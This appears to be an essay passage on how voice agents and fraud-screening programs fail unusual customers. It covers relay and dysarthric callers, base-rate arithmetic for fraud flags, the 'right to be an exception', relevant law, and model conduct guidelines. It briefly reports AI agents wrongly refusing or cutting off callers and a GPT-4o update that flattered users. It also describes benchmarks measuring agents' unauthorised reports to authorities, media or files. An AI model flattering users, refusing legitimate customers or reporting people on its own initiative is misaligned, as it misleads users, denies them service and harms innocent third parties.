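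*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which speech recognition error rates were often more than 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and more than 60% in severe cases. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell threefold for dysarthric speech and fivefold for other speech, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025). For example, starting rates of 60% and 20% would have fallen to 20% and 4%. The gap would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to 16, but the error rate for dysarthric speech would have gone from three times the rate for other speech to five times.

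The word error rate is a poor measure of whether the agent can do what the caller wants. Suppose a caller says, "Please move two hundred pounds to my savings account today." If the software drops "please", "my" and "today", the error rate is 30%, but the agent can still make the right transfer. If it hears "ten hundred" instead of "two hundred", the error rate is only 10%, but the bank moves five times the amount she asked for. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) also found that the word error rate alone is not enough to judge whether speech recognition is useful to someone with a speech disorder. The Interspeech challenge scored its entries for meaning as well as for words.

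The most important words in her request are "move", "two", "hundred" and "savings". If the software has a 70% chance of recognising each word correctly, independently of the others, it has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of recognising all four. At 40% per word, the chance is under 3%. Asking her to repeat herself is of limited help, because the software is likely to misrecognise the same sounds again. An agent that ends the call after three failed attempts would therefore deny service to the same people each time they called.

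Google's Project Euphonia showed that speech recognition models could make substantially fewer errors after further training on one person's recordings, and it has released tools that let people do this training themselves. But a bank's agent probably has no recordings of this caller, and she shouldn't have to record hundreds of phrases for every company she rings. It would be more practical to run the adapted model on her own phone and send the bank text, if the bank accepts it.

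### A customer with an odd pattern of payments

The third case involves no conversation. A woman employs five personal assistants and is usually awake at night, so she pays each of them in several small transfers at three in the morning. Once a month she withdraws a large sum in cash. All of this is lawful, but a fraud-screening program may classify it as somebody emptying a stolen account.

Suppose the program screens 100,000 customers, of whom 0.1%, or 100, are committing fraud. It flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the lawful customers. That gives

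- 0.90 × 100 = 90 fraudsters flagged
- 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 lawful customers flagged.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged customers, about 8%, are fraudsters. The program catches 90% of fraud and clears 99% of honest customers, but honest customers are so much more numerous that most of the people it flags are honest. A manager who knows those two rates could easily mistake a flag for near proof of guilt.

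The average of 1% can also hide large differences among honest customers. Suppose 3,000 of them have unusual patterns, and the program flags 20% of these. They receive 600 of the 999 wrongful flags. The other 96,900 receive 399, a rate of about 0.4%. So 3% of the honest customers receive 60% of the wrongful flags, and each of them is nearly 50 times as likely to be flagged as a customer in the other 97%.

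A flag is also weaker evidence of fraud when the customer has unusual patterns, so a bank that treats every flag alike will wrongly suspect these customers more often. If fraud is equally common in both groups, about 18% of flagged customers with ordinary patterns are fraudsters, compared with less than 0.5% of those with unusual patterns.

At a flagging rate of 20%, a group bears most of the burden only if it makes up more than about 2.5% of honest customers. Women who pay five assistants at night are far rarer than that. But customers with any of thirty different habits, each found in one customer in 1,000, would together exceed that share, even though no analyst would think of them as a group.

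### The right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, computer scientists at MIT, start from people of this kind. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose and judge data-driven rules by averages, and people differ, so every such rule fails some people.
2. Nobody can list these people in advance. A decision-maker who could would simply correct the rule.
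3. They are exceptions through no fault of their own, and a different set of training data might have produced different exceptions.
4. Organisations apply the rules quickly and repeatedly, so a rule that fails somebody once may fail them everywhere.
5. When a decision could seriously harm someone, good average performance is not enough to justify imposing it on that person.
6. So a decision-maker may impose such a harm only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more care is due.

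The first premise is familiar from models trained to minimise average error. The second needs some qualification, since a bank can predict quite well that its voice check will not work properly for people who use relay services. Cen and Raghavan are right, however, that having few examples is only one cause of exceptions. Another is that the rule lacks a relevant fact. The bank's records show transfers at three in the morning but not that the recipients are the customer's assistants, and more records of the same kind would not show that.

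The fourth premise answers the objection that human clerks also rely on generalisations. Different clerks make different mistakes, so one employer may accept an applicant whom another has rejected. If many welfare agencies use the same program and it wrongly rates somebody as a fraud risk, all of them may turn her down. Their refusals then affect the data used to train the next program, which learns to refuse her as well.

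The fifth premise is the argument's main moral claim. Cen and Raghavan support it with the idea of dignity as recognition, meaning respect for each person's particular circumstances. They compare it with the US Supreme Court's insistence in the 1970s that courts consider the individual offender before imposing a death sentence. Freezing a bank account does far less harm than an execution, and their argument allows for this by making the required care depend on the harm. However, they leave open how to measure harm, and most disputes about a bank or a call centre would depend on that.

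Cen and Raghavan argue that the right to be an exception guarantees consideration, not a favourable result, so people cannot claim it merely because they dislike a decision. A rule can make mistakes and still respect the right. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the sentence happened to be correct.

Another response is to use more information about each person in the rule. Cen and Raghavan accept that this helps up to a point. But the more exactly a program describes a person, the fewer similar people it can compare them with, and some facts about what they will do don't exist yet. Cen and Raghavan therefore ask decision-makers to consider the remaining uncertainty too, and to do less harm when it is large.

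That advice works best when only the person being judged can be harmed. In payment screening, doing less to a suspect may let a thief empty somebody else's account. Cen and Raghavan's proposed procedure for challenging a decision partly accounts for this. The person shows that the decision-maker failed to consider harm, individual circumstances or uncertainty properly. The decision-maker may answer that a different decision would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can then win by describing an alternative that avoids both. The woman who pays her assistants at night could easily do this, because the bank could have messaged her to ask whether the transfers were hers.

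### What the law provides

Disability law protects some of these people. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Businesses owe this duty to disabled people generally, so they must prepare before a particular customer contacts them. The *Haley* decision required similar foresight from people who dig up pavements. But disability law does not help a customer whose payments are unusual for reasons unrelated to disability, and Cen and Raghavan observe that data-driven exceptions do not correspond neatly to demographic groups.

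Rules on automated decisions apply regardless of why a person is unusual. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person reach a human, give her side and contest the result. National law may also authorise automated fraud screening, with its own safeguards. Freezing a bank customer's account would probably count as a significant effect. Hanging up on her once might not, but leaving her unable to reach the bank by telephone for a year surely should.

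### What conduct guidelines ask of language models

Many of the agents that now answer calls and letters run on large language models, and the companies that develop these models publish guidelines for how they should behave. The guidelines are relevant to people who act unusually because they cover how a model should handle odd requests and how it should treat people who are not its users.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats excessive caution as a real drawback, stating that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". It tells Claude, the company's model, to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a business that has deployed Claude gives it an unusual instruction, Claude should generally follow it as long as there could plausibly be a legitimate reason, even an unstated one. The document gives the example of an airline that forbids its assistant to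 discuss the weather. A new employee given the same instruction would assume that the airline didn't want to appear to be predicting delays. Claude should give a business less benefit of the doubt the more harmful its instruction could be.

Members of the public who use a product built on Claude also get a fair degree of trust, but somewhat less than the business that built it. Anthropic calls both groups "principals", meaning people whose instructions count. Claude should be honest and considerate towards other people, whose interests may still count, but it does not represent them. In a negotiation, for instance, it should bargain for its own side while treating the other side decently.

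A bank's customer can be either a user of an agent or a third party. The deaf man who rings the bank's agent is a user, although he speaks through somebody else. The woman whose payments an agent reviews overnight is a third party, and she can't explain herself because nobody is talking to her. She would benefit if developers extended the constitution's reasoning about the airline to her, since people who do something odd with their own money usually have a reason, even if an observer can't think of it.

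Giving businesses the benefit of the doubt could also work against unusual people. Suppose a bank tells its agent to end any call in which one person speaks for another. The instruction is plausible as a precaution against impostors, but it would exclude every relay caller. The constitution compares Claude to an employee who follows reasonable instructions but would refuse to break the law, so Claude should not apply the bank's instruction to relay calls in the United States. A model might not notice the conflict during a call, so it would be safer for the bank to write the exception into the instruction.

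OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the revised Spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, not only the user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) already told the model to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask questions where appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version keeps this advice and adds the option of offering a safer alternative.

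Mowshowitz also points out a change that matters to third parties. Users can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they could not do before. He regrets the change but suggests it may make little practical difference. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases. A relay caller whose card has also just failed a security check would be a hard case.

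Models do not always follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between specifications and behaviour. One example it gives is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, which the Model Spec discouraged. OpenAI attributed this partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are even less useful for protecting third parties, since a woman whose account an agent has frozen overnight has no way to rate it. A caller whom the agent has cut off can't rate it either if it asks for ratings only at the end of completed calls.

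A company can measure how often its agent wrongly refuses people by testing it on lawful but unusual cases and counting the refusals separately for each kind of case.

### Reports to somebody else

An agent with access to email can refuse a request, but it can also write to the police, a regulator or a customer's employer. Researchers have begun to test how often agents do this. According to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026), a test called SnitchBench measures how often agents contact government authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. Another, WhistleBench, also counts unauthorised attempts to write a report to a file. It varies the task's moral framing and complexity, and the agent's instructions and tools.

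Tests built around evidence of great harm don't show what an agent would do on thin evidence, such as a run of transfers at three in the morning. To find out, testers would need to vary the strength of the evidence and include cases in which the suspect has done nothing wrong. Mistakes could do considerable harm. If the screening program described above reported everybody it flagged, 999 of its 1,089 reports would accuse honest people, whose names would stay in investigators' files even if they received an apology.

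*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the law is also unsettled on who is liable for wrongful whistleblowing by a machine, and on whether whistleblower protections cover people who set up automated systems to report for them.

OpenAI's general approach gives its models little reason to investigate people on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, because the company would otherwise have to judge moral questions for everyone. This restraint does not help someone whose bank has instructed the agent to report anything unusual. Banks must make some reports, but they can still have a person examine the evidence before sending them.

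### A practical obligation

Developers could require an agent not to treat unusual behaviour alone as evidence of wrongdoing. Before refusing somebody, the agent would have to ask questions, and offer another way of communicating if the first one isn't working. It would also have to choose reversible steps over irreversible ones, and let the person reach a human with the power to change the outcome.

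| | Relay caller | Caller with dysarthria | Customer with odd payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is this a relay call?", if nobody has announced it | "Two hundred pounds, to savings?" | "Did you make these transfers?" |
| Other channel | Text chat | Text chat or the bank's app | A message in the app |
| Reversible step | Keep the line open | Wait for confirmation before moving money | Hold one payment and leave the account open |
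| Human | Someone trained to take relay calls | Someone who has time to listen | Someone who can see her history and release the payment |

None of the agent's questions are about why the person behaves as they do. The customer has to say whether the transfers are hers, which any customer might be asked, but she doesn't have to explain her disability or her sleeping habits. The agent should also remember her answer, because if it kept querying one in five of her payments, she would have to justify herself every week.

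Asking the customer makes sense even if the bank considers only costs. Suppose freezing an account prevents a loss of £1,000 if the customer is a fraudster and does £300 of harm if she isn't, for example because her assistants go unpaid. Freezing is then worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 300 ÷ 1,300, or 23%. A flag raises that probability to only 8%. A message that costs 50p in everyone's time and prevents half of the loss is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. That includes flagged customers with unusual patterns, whose probability of fraud is nearly 0.5%.

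Human review is the expensive part. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 1,089 flagged customers, the work would take about 91 hours. If messages settled nine in ten cases first, it would take about nine hours. Human review can also fail, since people hang up on relay calls and a Waymo worker wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. The reviewer needs to know about relay services and to see more than the program's score.

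Offering another way to communicate often takes little effort, but somebody has to set it up in advance. Google's account of Live Relay describes a deaf man whose internet provider knew he was deaf but could not help him by text, email or chat when his connection failed.

### Fraudsters also look unusual

Banks look for unusual payments because fraudsters often make them. If 90% of fraudsters and 3% of honest customers behave unusually, the behaviour raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 2.9%. So the first part of the obligation is not literally true, because unusual behaviour can be evidence, and an agent that ignored it would miss some fraud. But about 97 of every 100 customers who behave unusually are honest. It would be more accurate to say that unusual behaviour can justify a question but never, by itself, a refusal or a report.

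Merchants have already faced this problem with relay calls. In 2007 the FCC said it had received complaints that people without disabilities were posing as deaf customers on internet relay services, often to buy goods with stolen or fake cards. Merchants had reason to distrust relay orders. The FCC listed signs of fraud they could look for, but repeated that they could not refuse relay calls. The National Association of the Deaf argued that businesses should apply well-established safeguards to every call, and that deaf customers should not bear the burden of other people's fraud.

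This seems right even on figures that favour the merchants. If 5% of relay orders were fraudulent, 50 times the rate for other orders, a merchant who refused them all would turn away 19 honest customers for every thief, and the thief could call back on an ordinary line. Checking whether the card is stolen catches the thief on either line and is little trouble for honest callers.

Some thieves will lie when the agent asks them a question. The bank should therefore send the question through a channel that the thief is unlikely to control, such as the app on the customer's registered phone, and in a form that the customer can use. A voice call to a deaf customer would be inconsiderate and would not verify the payment. A customer deceived by a swindler is harder to protect, because she will truthfully confirm that she made the payment. The bank's best option is probably to hold only that payment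 while a person talks to her. This may be worth some delay to honest customers if the sum is large and the recipient is new.

The law also limits asking. In Britain and the United States, a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities generally may not tell her. It can still ask routine questions about a payment, but the best time to ask is before anyone decides whether there is something to report.
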